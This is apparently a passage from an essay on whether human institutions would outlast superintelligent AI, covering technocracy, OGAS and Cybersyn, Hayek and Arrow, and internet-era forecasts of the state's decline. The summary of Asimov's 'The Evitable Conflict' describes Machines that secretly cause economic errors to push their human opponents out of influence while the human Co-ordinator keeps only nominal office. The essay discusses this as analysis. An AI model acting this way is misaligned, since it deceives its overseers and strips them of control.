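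Spain abolished the mita in 1812, but Dell argues that its effects lasted through other institutions. Colonial officials had restricted large estates inside the mita area because estates would compete with the mines for workers. Landowners outside the area had secure titles and later lobbied successfully for roads. Communities inside it held land in common until the Peruvian government abolished communal ownership without giving peasants enforceable titles, and land seizures and rebellions followed. Mita districts still have poorer road connections and more subsistence farmers.

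The economist Morgan Kelly has argued in a series of papers that studies like this can mistake geographical patterns for the effects of history. Nearby places tend to resemble one another, so a thousand neighbouring households provide much less independent information than a thousand unrelated ones. Many things also change gradually across a map, so two of them can look connected when they are not. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* applied simple checks for such trends to 25 leading studies, and the reported effects typically shrank by more than half.

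Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, used 250 imaginary towns to demonstrate the problem. They gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value, generated independently of each other but with realistic similarities between neighbours. A standard test that ignored those similarities found a significant relationship in 38 percent of their simulations, when it should have found one in about 5 percent.

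They then retested one leading result from each of 30 studies, including Dell's. Adding a simple trend in longitude and latitude raised the p-value for Dell's result (the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect) from 0.001 to 0.321. After a more thorough correction, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5 percent level, and two more at the 10 percent level.

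Dell's defenders can reply that the original study already reported a version with a flexible trend in longitude and latitude. In that version, the estimated loss of consumption barely changed in the widest sample but became much less certain. A very flexible trend can also absorb part of a real effect. Conley and Kelly say that they are not trying to disprove any individual study and that an insignificant result does not show that an effect is absent. They think history's legacies could be overwhelming or trivial, and that the available data are not enough to tell which.

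The documents recording Spanish land policy do not depend on any of these tests, so it is reasonable to believe that the mita shaped southern Peru long after 1812, even though any exact figure for its effect today is doubtful. If so, an abolished institution can still influence its successors. Even a government run by AI might inherit property rights and borders that human governments established.

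### What these cases imply about superintelligence

How much these cases should reassure defenders of human institutions depends partly on how far technology determines the shape of society. Technological determinists think that inventions push societies in directions that people can do little to change. Their critics answer that people decide which technologies to build and how to use them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that each view can be right at a different scale. A single society may choose freely for a time, but military and economic competition tends to eliminate choices that leave it weaker than its rivals.

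Japan's ancient office of emperor survived by conversion to a new purpose. Japan's rulers had kept most foreigners out for two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. By 1868 the shogun's government had fallen, and the new leaders went on to create a conscript army and abolish the privileges of the samurai, all in the emperor's name.

Pierson allowed for this kind of competition as an exception, so path dependence protects institutions least where rivalry is strongest. A parliament might keep control of school policy for decades after an AI system could run schools better. But it might lose control of defence much sooner if governments that waited for human decisions lost wars to governments that did not.

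The choice of cases also makes institutions look more durable than they are. The papacy, Parliament and the sovereign state are famous because they survived. Venice's Great Council had lasted for centuries when it voted to end the republic in May 1797, under threat from Napoleon's army. The Holy Roman Empire ended in 1806 and the Ottoman caliphate in 1924. A fairer test would start with every institution of a given kind and count the survivors. Pierson reports that the sociologist Theda Skocpol did this for very large American voluntary associations. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten still enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (or half that share for single-sex groups) a century or more after their founding. Even this count leaves out associations that never became large.

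A handful of cases also cannot give a reliable probability. In the urn example, recorded history is closer to one urn than to a hundred, and a person who had watched only one urn fill up would know little about how the next would turn out.

The most important difference from the past is that people staffed every institution discussed here, before and after it changed. Several of the reasons these institutions lasted depended on human limitations. Lawyers defend a familiar legal code partly because learning another would take years, whereas an AI system that could master a new code in hours would lose little by switching. AI could also make it much easier to design and set up a replacement. But the need for coordination might still favour the old institutions, because even very capable systems would need some common rules for dealing with one another and with people, and everyone would already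 know the existing ones.

A common reply is that people made the same prediction about earlier technologies and were wrong. In 1957 the political scientist John Herz predicted the demise of the territorial state. He argued that states had replaced castles and walled towns because states could protect the people inside their frontiers, and that bombers and nuclear missiles meant they no longer could. He withdrew the forecast in 1968 because nuclear powers had been cautious about using their weapons and peoples leaving the European empires wanted states of their own.

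Herz was right about the weapons, since no state can reliably protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. His mistake is a good reason to doubt any argument that an institution will end simply because of what a technology can do. But it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a superintelligent system could do the work of government. Nuclear weapons could destroy a government but could not do its work, so people still had to write the laws and run the ministries.

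## The idea of government by experts and computers, 1820 to 1989

Long before electronic computers, some European writers argued that experts could do the work of government and make politics unnecessary. In 1819 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon asked readers to imagine that France suddenly lost its 3,000 best scientists, engineers, bankers, farmers and craftsmen. He thought the country would need at least a generation to recover. If it instead lost 30,000 princes, ministers, bishops, judges and rich landowners, he argued, people would grieve, but others could easily take over their duties. He later proposed a parliament in which engineers and artists would suggest public works, scientists would examine the plans and leading industrialists would carry them out.

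Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, turned this idea into a forecast in *Anti-Dühring* (1878). He argued that states exist because a ruling class needs force to hold down the people it exploits. Once the workers had taken over the factories and the land on behalf of society, classes would disappear and the state would gradually die out, or "wither away" in the best-known English translation. "The administration of things" would replace the government of persons. Someone would still have to decide how much steel to make and who should get it, but Engels expected these decisions to cause no political conflict. The communist governments that later claimed him as an authority instead built unusually powerful states.

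American engineers reached a similar conclusion without the class struggle. The technocracy movement, led by Howard Scott, became a national sensation in the winter of 1932 to 1933, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Scott blamed the price system for leaving factories idle while people went without goods. He wanted to measure production in units of energy and give every adult an equal allowance of energy certificates to spend. Engineers would run each industry, and a board of their chiefs would replace elected government. The press lost interest within months, after reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his engineering career and after the New Deal offered the unemployed quicker help. The technocrats never governed anything, so their scheme was never tested.

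### The governing machine

Computers entered the discussion in December 1948, when the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener in *Le Monde*. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the review, in which Dubarle imagined a "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. It would collect data on production, markets and the like, predict how people would probably behave and work out the government's best move. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every field. It could use this knowledge to make everyone else choose between ruin and cooperation with its plan, without using violence.

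Dubarle doubted that anyone would build the machine soon. It would need an enormous amount of data, and people change their behaviour in response to what a government does, so the patterns it relied on would keep changing. Gallup's pollsters had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election victory. Dubarle thought the machine's predictions could be stable only if most people did not understand what was happening to them or willingly deferred to a few privileged leaders. He feared a world state that kept the masses statistically happy through deliberate injustice.

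Wiener replied in 1950 that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He was more worried that a small group would use such machines to control everyone else, or that leaders would treat people mechanically even without machines. He also warned that a machine able to learn would not necessarily make the decisions its owners would have made or would accept. Control by the wrong people and loss of human control are still the two main fears about AI in government.

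Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict", also from 1950, describes a world in which four Machines coordinate the economy and a human World Co-ordinator holds the highest office. He notices small errors in production and suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin realises that the Machines expected this disobedience and allowed for it. The Machines are causing the errors to ease their opponents out of influential jobs, because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. This is an example of hollowing out, since the Co-ordinator keeps his office but has lost control of the economy.

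### OGAS and Cybersyn

The Soviet Union had a practical reason to want something like Dubarle's machine. Its planners set output targets for thousands of products, mostly with paper forms and negotiation, and their plans were often out of date before they took effect. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network that became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "all-state automated system". It would have had one centre in Moscow, up to 200 more in other large cities and about 20,000 access points in factories and offices, all linked by telephone lines. Factories would report their stocks and output as these changed, so planners could adjust the plan continuously. Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments, but a senior colleague persuaded him to drop that part.

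Glushkov estimated the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and told the leadership that the project would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined. In October 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, approved only a much smaller programme. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, had opposed the full network, and the central statistics agency had spent years fighting for control of it. Ministries then built hundreds of their own computer centres, many of which could not exchange data. The historian Benjamin Peters attributes the failure mainly to this rivalry between officials. Factory managers also had little reason to help, since many hid spare materials and understated what they could produce in order to get easier targets.

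Chile got further with much less equipment. Salvador Allende's socialist government was rapidly taking over private companies, and in July 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run them. Their system, Cybersyn, collected a few figures from each factory, such as output, use of raw materials and absenteeism. Staff sent these by telex, a network of typewriters, to a computer in Santiago. A program compared each figure with its normal range and warned the factory's own managers if something looked wrong. The warning would go to the officials above them only if the managers failed to solve the problem within an agreed time.

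The telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against Allende. Officials exchanged up to 2,000 messages a day to find out where goods were running short and which roads and loyal drivers they could use to deliver more. This helped the government keep food and fuel moving, though the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The rest of Cybersyn achieved less. Figures often arrived too late to act on, the economic simulator remained experimental, and officials never used the operations room to run the economy. The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973 and dismantled the room.

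Beer's software for Cybersyn never calculated a plan for the whole economy, although the libertarian Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* presents the project as an attempt to replace the market with a computer. Cybersyn is important because it combined feedback from factories with human decisions, as Fernández Salguero (2026) points out in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*.

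People with political or military power ended both projects. By the time communist rule collapsed across eastern Europe in 1989, no government had tried to run an economy through a network like OGAS. The poor record of Soviet planning is therefore strong evidence against planning by ministries but much weaker evidence against planning by computers.

### Hayek's objection from knowledge

Economists had been arguing about whether planning could work even in principle since 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started what became known as the socialist calculation debate. He argued that if the state owned every factory and machine, nobody would trade them, so they would have no real prices and planners could not tell which way of making something was cheapest. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error,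 raising a price when there was a shortage and lowering it when there was a surplus.

The best-known reply to Lange is Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek agreed that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic for anyone who had all the relevant information, but argued that nobody has it. Each person knows a little about particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty, and much of this knowledge is useful only briefly. Statistics cannot convey it to a planner, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

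That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied this knowledge without anyone having to gather all the facts in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers on the other side of the world then use less tin, and some switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know about the mine.

In a 1967 essay, Lange replied that computers had made his own trial-and-error method unnecessary. Planners could now solve the equations by computer in less than a second, so he considered the market a slow calculating device from before the electronic age. But he conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and he expected socialist countries to keep selling consumer goods through markets.

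Lange's reply deals with how to solve the equations, whereas Hayek had mainly asked how planners would get the numbers to put into them. The two problems can have different answers. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) explains that in an election, for example, the voters hold the information but a central commission counts the votes.

### How long a plan takes to compute

Lange was also too optimistic about the equations. The American statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long a computer would need to find the best plan for the Soviet economy. Shalizi assumed the easiest realistic case, linear programming, in which making twice as much of something takes exactly twice the inputs. With the best general method then known, the number of steps was roughly proportional to

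(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities the planners must choose, m is the number of constraints, such as available labour and steel, and ε (epsilon) is the error they will accept. If m grows in proportion to n, the time grows as n^3.5. A problem 1,000 times larger then takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, commercial software could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so a plan must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With just 1,000 locations, the plan has 12 billion quantities instead of 12 million, and the computing time rises from one second to 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

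Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because the error enters the formula only through a logarithm, so allowing an error of 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent saves just a third of the time. Calculating only the right prices and letting firms do the rest would not help either, since no known method of finding the prices was any quicker. Planners could split the economy into parts and optimise each one separately, but the parts would then behave much like firms in a market.

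Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is based on the algorithms known in 2012. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows roughly as n^2.37. At that rate, a problem 1,000 times larger takes about 13 million times as long, so if the smaller problem took one second, the larger one would take five months. The method is too cumbersome for practical use, so five months is not a realistic forecast, but it shows how much a better algorithm can change the estimate. A planner could also exploit the fact that most products in a real economy need only a small fraction of all possible inputs.

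Fixed costs also make the problem harder, because they break the assumption that inputs rise in proportion to output. An airline, for example, must pay for a pilot and a plane even if it carries one passenger. No known method solves all planning problems with fixed costs in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size. Markets don't solve them perfectly either. To replace human decision-makers, a superintelligent planner would need only a better plan than they could produce, not the best possible one.

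### Would superintelligence answer Hayek?

The answer depends partly on whether Hayek's objection rests on the nature of knowledge or on the limits of human minds. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) takes the first view and treats decentralisation as necessary because of what knowledge is like. But many of Hayek's reasons concern what one person or office can learn and process. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which restates Austrian economics as formal logic, explicitly covers only planners with human kinds of limits, not a godlike one.

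Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office process far more of that data. They modelled a company with N similar local managers, whose head office can keep track of only K of their operations. Once local knowledge can be transferred, central control is sure to be more efficient in their model if

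λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ (lambda) is the number of times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when the head office coordinates it with other operations, and α (alpha) is the share of the effort's ordinary value that the manager could realise alone. Suppose a chain has 100 shops and α is one half. If the head office can keep track of 20 shops, λ must be about 7.6 to guarantee that central control is better. If AI lets the head office keep track of all 100, a λ of about 1.5 is enough.

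Retailers were centralizing decisions well before modern AI. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers, rather than local ones, came to decide what each store would stock. But Walmart buys and sells at prices it does not set alone and can judge its decisions by profit, while a planner for the whole economy would have neither guide. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb doubts that a model of one firm supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He adds that AI might equally give a local restaurant the forecasting skills of a head office, making the head office less necessary.

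Direct tests of AI planning are still artificial. Fernández Salguero built simulated economies with 150 industries and compared a computer planner with two kinds of market. In the test economies, the planner's average harm score, which combined shortages, inequality, pollution and other failures, was 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. Only the planner could use the table showing which industries supply which. About 41 percent of industries in a typical run had no firms, and the rules fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

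A superintelligence would probably solve most of the computing problem and make local facts much easier to collect. It would have more trouble with facts that people want to hide. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for factories that lie to the planners, and managers with their own capable AI systems could lie more skilfully. Dubarle's difficulty would also remain, because people and their machines would react to each new plan. Some information doesn't exist until people choose, since shoppers often don't know what they want until they see what is on sale.

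Even if Hayek was right, his argument is a case for markets, not for parliaments. He objected to a single planner, human or not. An economy in which millions of AI systems traded with each other would avoid his objection and could still leave human governments with little to decide. A ruling AI could also keep markets for the same reason human governments do.

### Conflicting values and Arrow's theorem

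Before a computer can look for the best plan, someone has to tell it what "best" means. Shalizi points out that planners must decide how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy, and likewise for every other pair of goods. People disagree about these choices, as they do about how much to spend on old people or whether to allow abortion, and more data will not necessarily settle their disagreements. Engels expected this kind of conflict to disappear along with social classes, but people of the same class can want different things.

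Voting seems the obvious way to combine people's preferences. Suppose three voters must decide whether to spend a budget surplus on hospitals, schools or tax cuts, and they rank the options as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospitals | Schools | Tax cuts |
| Ben | Schools | Tax cuts | Hospitals |
| Carla | Tax cuts | Hospitals | Schools |

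Ana and Carla prefer hospitals to schools, so hospitals win that vote by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer schools to tax cuts, and Ben and Carla prefer tax cuts to hospitals. Each option loses to another, so the majority has no consistent ranking, even though each voter does. If the group votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner without voting. Tax cuts win if the first vote is between hospitals and schools, and hospitals win if it is between schools and tax cuts.

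The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Arrow showed that no method of turning their rankings into one consistent collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
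- The collective order of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all his conditions, so a superintelligence could not find one either. It might make cycles less frequent, for example by discovering a cheaper way to build hospitals that left money for schools, or by finding a compromise that all three voters preferred. Cycles cannot occur if the options fit on a single scale, such as low to high spending, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point.

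Arrow's conditions also use only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. A machine that could measure how much Ana cares about hospitals would have more information. But it would still need a rule for weighing Ana's gain against Ben's loss, and choosing that rule is another question of values. Superintelligence therefore does not answer the disagreement objection, although it could reduce the number of disputes the objection applies to.

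The objection refutes the belief that enough knowledge would make politics unnecessary, but it does not show that humans will keep making political decisions. Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments too, and they use procedures that break one of its conditions or let the order of votes decide the outcome. An AI system could do the same, or it could impose its own ranking. Asimov's Machines act on their own judgment of what would harm humanity, and people who disagree with them lose their jobs.

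## The forecast that the internet would dissolve the state, 1990 to 2026

Lange and Glushkov expected computers to help governments run an economy from the centre. In the 1990s, as the internet spread, several American and British writers predicted that computers would instead put people and their money beyond any government's reach. Some of these predictions included dates and numbers, so they can now be checked.

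### Predictions of an untaxable world

On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. John Perry Barlow, who had co-founded a civil-liberties group called the Electronic Frontier Foundation, replied the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the world's governments. He argued that states keep order by physical force and that online identities have no bodies to use it on. China, the United States and other countries were putting up what he called guard posts at the frontiers of cyberspace, and he expected these to fail before long. But he accepted that governments would go on ruling people's bodies.

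A year later, *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the American financier James Dale Davidson and the former *Times* editor William Rees-Mogg, supplied an economic argument. They thought that the size of governments depends on how profitable large-scale violence is. A steelworks cannot leave the country, so a government can threaten its owner and tax it heavily. A business that needs only a portable computer and a satellite link can move to wherever taxes are lowest, and encryption can hide its dealings from tax collectors. They predicted that governments would therefore have to stop charging more than their services were worth, and that their taxing capacity would fall by 50 to 70 percent. Governments could not make up the loss by printing money, because the rich would hold private digital currencies.

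Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that nation-states would then break up into smaller, overlapping jurisdictions that competed for residents. By 2025, they expected the online economy to have many millions of participants and no taxes. They thought governments would fight back by restricting the new technology, seizing property and even holding rich people to ransom, but that these measures would work only for a while. Refuting their forecast therefore requires evidence that governments' resistance worked, not just that governments resisted.

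### How governments reached people online

States mostly kept their authority over the internet. *Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) describes how governments repeatedly asserted that authority. It begins with a French case against Yahoo, whose auction site let people in France see Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo argued that it could not tell where its visitors were, so it would have to obey every country's laws at once. But *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway* (Gannon) recounts that software that could locate users appeared during the lawsuit. Yahoo also had assets in France, and it lost the case.

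Movius (2007) objects that this case does not show technology enforcing national borders, because Yahoo removed the items for everyone, including Americans who could legally buy them. The objection is fair, but the outcome is even worse for Barlow's forecast, because a French court had changed what Americans could buy on Yahoo.

Governments also found that they could put pressure on the companies between publishers and readers instead of pursuing either group. In 2000 a group of entrepreneurs opened a "data haven" on Sealand, an old wartime fort off the English coast, to host material that other countries might ban. The business still needed card companies to take payments, telecommunications companies to carry the data and internet providers to deliver it, and all of those companies had offices and staff in countries where governments could enforce their laws.

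The central directory that matches website names to numerical addresses was another point of control. In the late 1990s Jon Postel, an engineer who had helped run it from the start, told most of the other operators to copy the directory from his server. He backed down after White House officials threatened him with legal action.

China filtered its internet connections to the rest of the world. Some users got around the filters with masking software, or wrote "cabbage" to mean "democracy". Goldsmith and Wu thought this hardly mattered, because a control can work without being perfect. Many drivers break the speed limit, but few double it. Similarly, filters could put a democratic movement at a serious disadvantage without stopping every conversation. Movius thinks Goldsmith and Wu dismissed the people who evade controls too quickly, and Mueller (2006), in *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, accused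 them of "premature triumphalism" on behalf of the nation-state.

Events in 2011 gave both sides evidence, though the internet endangered particular rulers more than states. Protesters in Tunisia and Egypt organised partly through social media and brought down their presidents, but the army was back in power in Egypt by 2013. China's leaders studied those revolts and tightened their own controls, and no similar revolt followed there.

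### What happened to tax revenue

Tax revenue is the best numerical test of *The Sovereign Individual*, because its argument depends on governments running out of money. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives averages for its 38 members, most of them rich countries, in *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025).

| Tax revenue as a percentage of GDP | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
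|---|---|---|---|---|
| All taxes | 30.8 | 32.9 | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| Personal income tax | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Value added tax | 5.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 |

The provisional average for 2024 was 34.1 percent, the highest on record. If revenue had fallen by 50 to 70 percent from its 2000 level, the average would have been about 10 to 16 percent. The 1990 column covers fewer countries because the figures for most of the formerly communist members start later, so the comparison with 2000 is safer.

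The breakdown of tax revenue counts against the forecast even more than the total does. Company profits are among the easiest kinds of income to move abroad, so if the forecast were right, revenue from taxing them should have shrunk first, but it grew. Countries did compete on tax, and most OECD countries have substantially cut their rates on companies and individuals since the mid-1980s, but they often made up the lost revenue by abolishing tax reliefs. Growing profits may also have helped.

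The averages conceal large differences between countries. Between 2000 and 2024 the ratio fell from 50.0 to 41.4 percent in Sweden and from 28.3 to 25.6 percent in the United States, while in Mexico it rose from 10.9 to 18.3 percent. Ireland's fall, from 30.8 to 21.7 percent, is closer to evidence against the forecast than for it. In 2015 multinational companies moved valuable assets to Ireland on paper, which made its GDP jump and the ratio drop. Ireland now gets more than a fifth of its tax revenue from companies, compared with an OECD average of 12 percent. The companies moved their wealth to a small, low-tax country, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted, but the Irish government still taxed it.

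Poorer regions collect less tax, but their revenues show no sign of collapse either. In Asia and the Pacific, the average tax-to-GDP ratio rose for the fourth year running in 2024, to 19.7 percent, according to the OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia-Pacific tax revenues in 2024* (2026).

These ratios would miss income that people hid from both tax collectors and statisticians. But digital payment has mostly made income easier to see. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) point out in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that the move from cash to electronic payments helped suppress black markets in countries such as India. Bitcoin gave money launderers new options, but it also records every transaction in a public ledger.

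### What the forecasters got right

Rhodes (2021), in *The march of the sovereign individuals*, credits Davidson and Rees-Mogg with foreseeing digital currencies, the success of low-tax city-states and a nationalist backlash among people who lost out from globalisation. They were badly wrong about large states, predicting that by 2025 China, the United States and the European Union would be close to collapse or would have turned into voluntary associations. Rhodes thinks they could not fully separate what was likely from what they wanted.

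Barlow still defended his declaration twenty years later. Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) calls the copyright wars perhaps his strongest example. American courts closed the music-sharing service Napster in 2001, but people went on copying music. Governments never gained complete control of the internet, but they did not need it to survive.

Admirers of *The Sovereign Individual* can answer that it was early, since it predicted that the whole transformation would take a lifetime. This defense keeps the general idea but gives up the predictions tied to specific dates, and admirers now have to explain why the next thirty years should go differently. Some writers think AI is the reason.

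### Transaction costs and the size of government

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, made the case in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). "Leviathan" was Thomas Hobbes's word for the all-powerful state. Hammond's argument starts with transaction costs, which are the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms, checking that they do what they promised and enforcing the deal if they don't.

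The economist Ronald Coase used these costs in 1937 to explain why companies exist. A newspaper could hire different drivers every morning, but finding and supervising them would take so much time that employing a few is cheaper. Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. Thousands of people living near a smoky factory cannot practically negotiate with its owner over how much smoke to accept, so the government taxes or limits the smoke. If each neighbour had an AI agent that could negotiate at almost no cost, there would be less need for the government to step in.

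Hammond's example from the internet age is the taxi trade. City commissions licensed taxis because passengers could not judge a driver in advance. Apps such as Uber replaced much of that work with ratings and tracking, and by his figures taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years in markets such as New York. But government regulation followed, as it did with the internet itself. New York's taxi commission also licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars and moved to set minimum pay.

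Easier monitoring can also make governments bigger. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines reached new areas, politicians could monitor distant officials, and the bureaucracy grew. Before that, politicians had relied on small networks of people they trusted.

Hammond nevertheless expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, partly because companies will adopt it faster and partly because constitutions restrain governments more than companies. For instance, if AI could detect lies from a person's face, the US Constitution would still protect a defendant from having to give evidence against himself, while an employer could secretly use the software on staff.

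The third Foundation for American Innovation essay turns this into a timeline. In the early 2030s, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and regulators can no longer keep track of the economy. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. People turn to private arbitration, private schools and gated towns. After 2040, the world consists of police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with highly digital governments like Estonia's.

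Unlike Davidson and Rees-Mogg, Hammond doubts that a patchwork of tiny independent jurisdictions would last. He thinks stronger neighbours would conquer them or they would merge for protection, as the small states of early modern Europe did. His timeline is a scenario, and today's healthy tax figures don't disprove a decline he places in the 2030s.

### The narrow corridor

Hammond warns of two opposite dangers, an idea he takes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argued that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society. On a graph with the power of society along the bottom and the power of the state up the side, free countries lie in a narrow band running diagonally upwards. The "despotic Leviathan", a state that society cannot restrain, lies above the band. The "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect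 rights, lies below it.

A country can stay in the corridor while state and society both grow stronger. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI model to plot countries' paths since 1789. For Britain between 1829 and 1838, the model's output included factory towns, newspapers and political unions as developments that strengthened society, and cited Acemoglu and Robinson's treatment of the period as one of balanced growth. Because the prompt specified the theory to apply, this result illustrates the theory but is not independent evidence for it.

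Bullock and colleagues, who include Hammond, ask what would happen to this balance under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow the political scientist James C. Scott's idea of legibility, that a government can regulate only what it can measure. AI could let officials track payments, movements and conversations in far more detail. It could also help people invent false identities and intricate financial structures, and billions of AI agents might produce more activity than any office could track. Bullock and colleagues call this contest a "legibility arms race".

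A government that won it could enforce every law all the time, but few laws were written to be enforced that way. In 2022 Tesla recalled self-driving software that rolled through empty junctions instead of stopping. Human drivers do this constantly and police mostly ignore it, but the software made each case visible to the regulator. Enforcing laws this strictly against people would be oppressive even if a freely elected parliament had passed every law.

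If the state becomes too weak, a parliament may go on passing laws that nobody has to obey. If it becomes too strong, the state survives and may even flourish, but whoever commands its machines no longer needs parliament's cooperation. Tax revenue would reveal only the first danger, so the figures that refute *The Sovereign Individual* are not evidence against the second.

### Whether the same controls would work on AI

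Governments enforced their laws on the internet through people and equipment on their territory, and the most advanced AI depends even more on equipment. Developers train the largest models in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, too large to hide on an offshore platform like Sealand. Only a few factories can make the chips these centres need, and they rely on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum essay on US policy, argues that existing laws seem adequate for the government to take control of AGI as a military technology.

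Very few governments have this advantage, however. France could pressure Yahoo because Yahoo had property there. A country with no advanced chips or data centres could still ban a foreign AI service, but would then have to do without it. Even if the sovereign individual never appeared, such a country might lose much of its independence to Washington, Beijing or a foreign company.

A government might find it hard to threaten a company with shutting down its data centres, even if they were in the government's own territory. Hammond expects the US government to depend on private companies for nearly all its computing by the late 2030s. If its courts and tax offices ran on one company's models, switching those models off would hurt the government as much as the company.

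Open models, which anyone can download and run, also weaken the controls. Once people have copies on their own machines, no company can withdraw the model, even under a court order. Hammond's scenario assumed that the gap between open and closed models would widen, but by late 2026 the best open models were only months behind. Controlling the leading companies may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

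This matters less for taxation than it seems. A person with a powerful open model still lives in a house, and probably has a bank account and an employer or customers. Even if some people evade tax, a government that collects it from nineteen people in twenty can still pay its police. Tax authorities can also use AI. Bullock and colleagues note that the US tax service's automated audits have fallen heavily on poor families, because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. Better AI could handle the complicated returns of the rich, the opposite of what Hammond's earlier timeline assumed.

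Imperfect control works much less well against weapons. If an open model could help an amateur make a deadly virus, stopping 95% of the people who tried would not be enough. The first Foundation for American Innovation essay notes that nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and that governments responded with airport searches and mass surveillance that continued after the fear had faded. Cheap, dangerous AI might have the same effect on a larger scale. Open models would then give the state a reason to watch everyone, even though their supporters value them as a check on the state.

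Speed is the best reason to think that AI could succeed where the internet failed. Governments had years to learn how to police the internet, and the judges in the Yahoo case could wait for the software they needed. Path dependence, which protects old institutions, also makes them slow to use new tools. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested a system for detecting fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies it flagged did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no procedure for doing so. Private companies are also slowed by restrictions on what staff may use and a shortage of training, so the gap between them and governments may be smaller than Hammond assumes.

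The internet also exposed an enforcement problem in Hammond's private alternatives to government. Goldsmith and Wu found that the auction site eBay had depended on American law and police to deal with fraud. As a young libertarian, Hammond had seen eBay as a sign that online communities could govern themselves. An AI arbitrator might settle a dispute in an afternoon, and a platform could expel a loser who refused to pay. But to take the loser's house, the platform would need either a state's help or its own armed force. A company that used such force across a territory, and got people there to accept its right to do so, would be a state by Weber's definition.

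## Enhanced humans and political equality, 1997 to 2026

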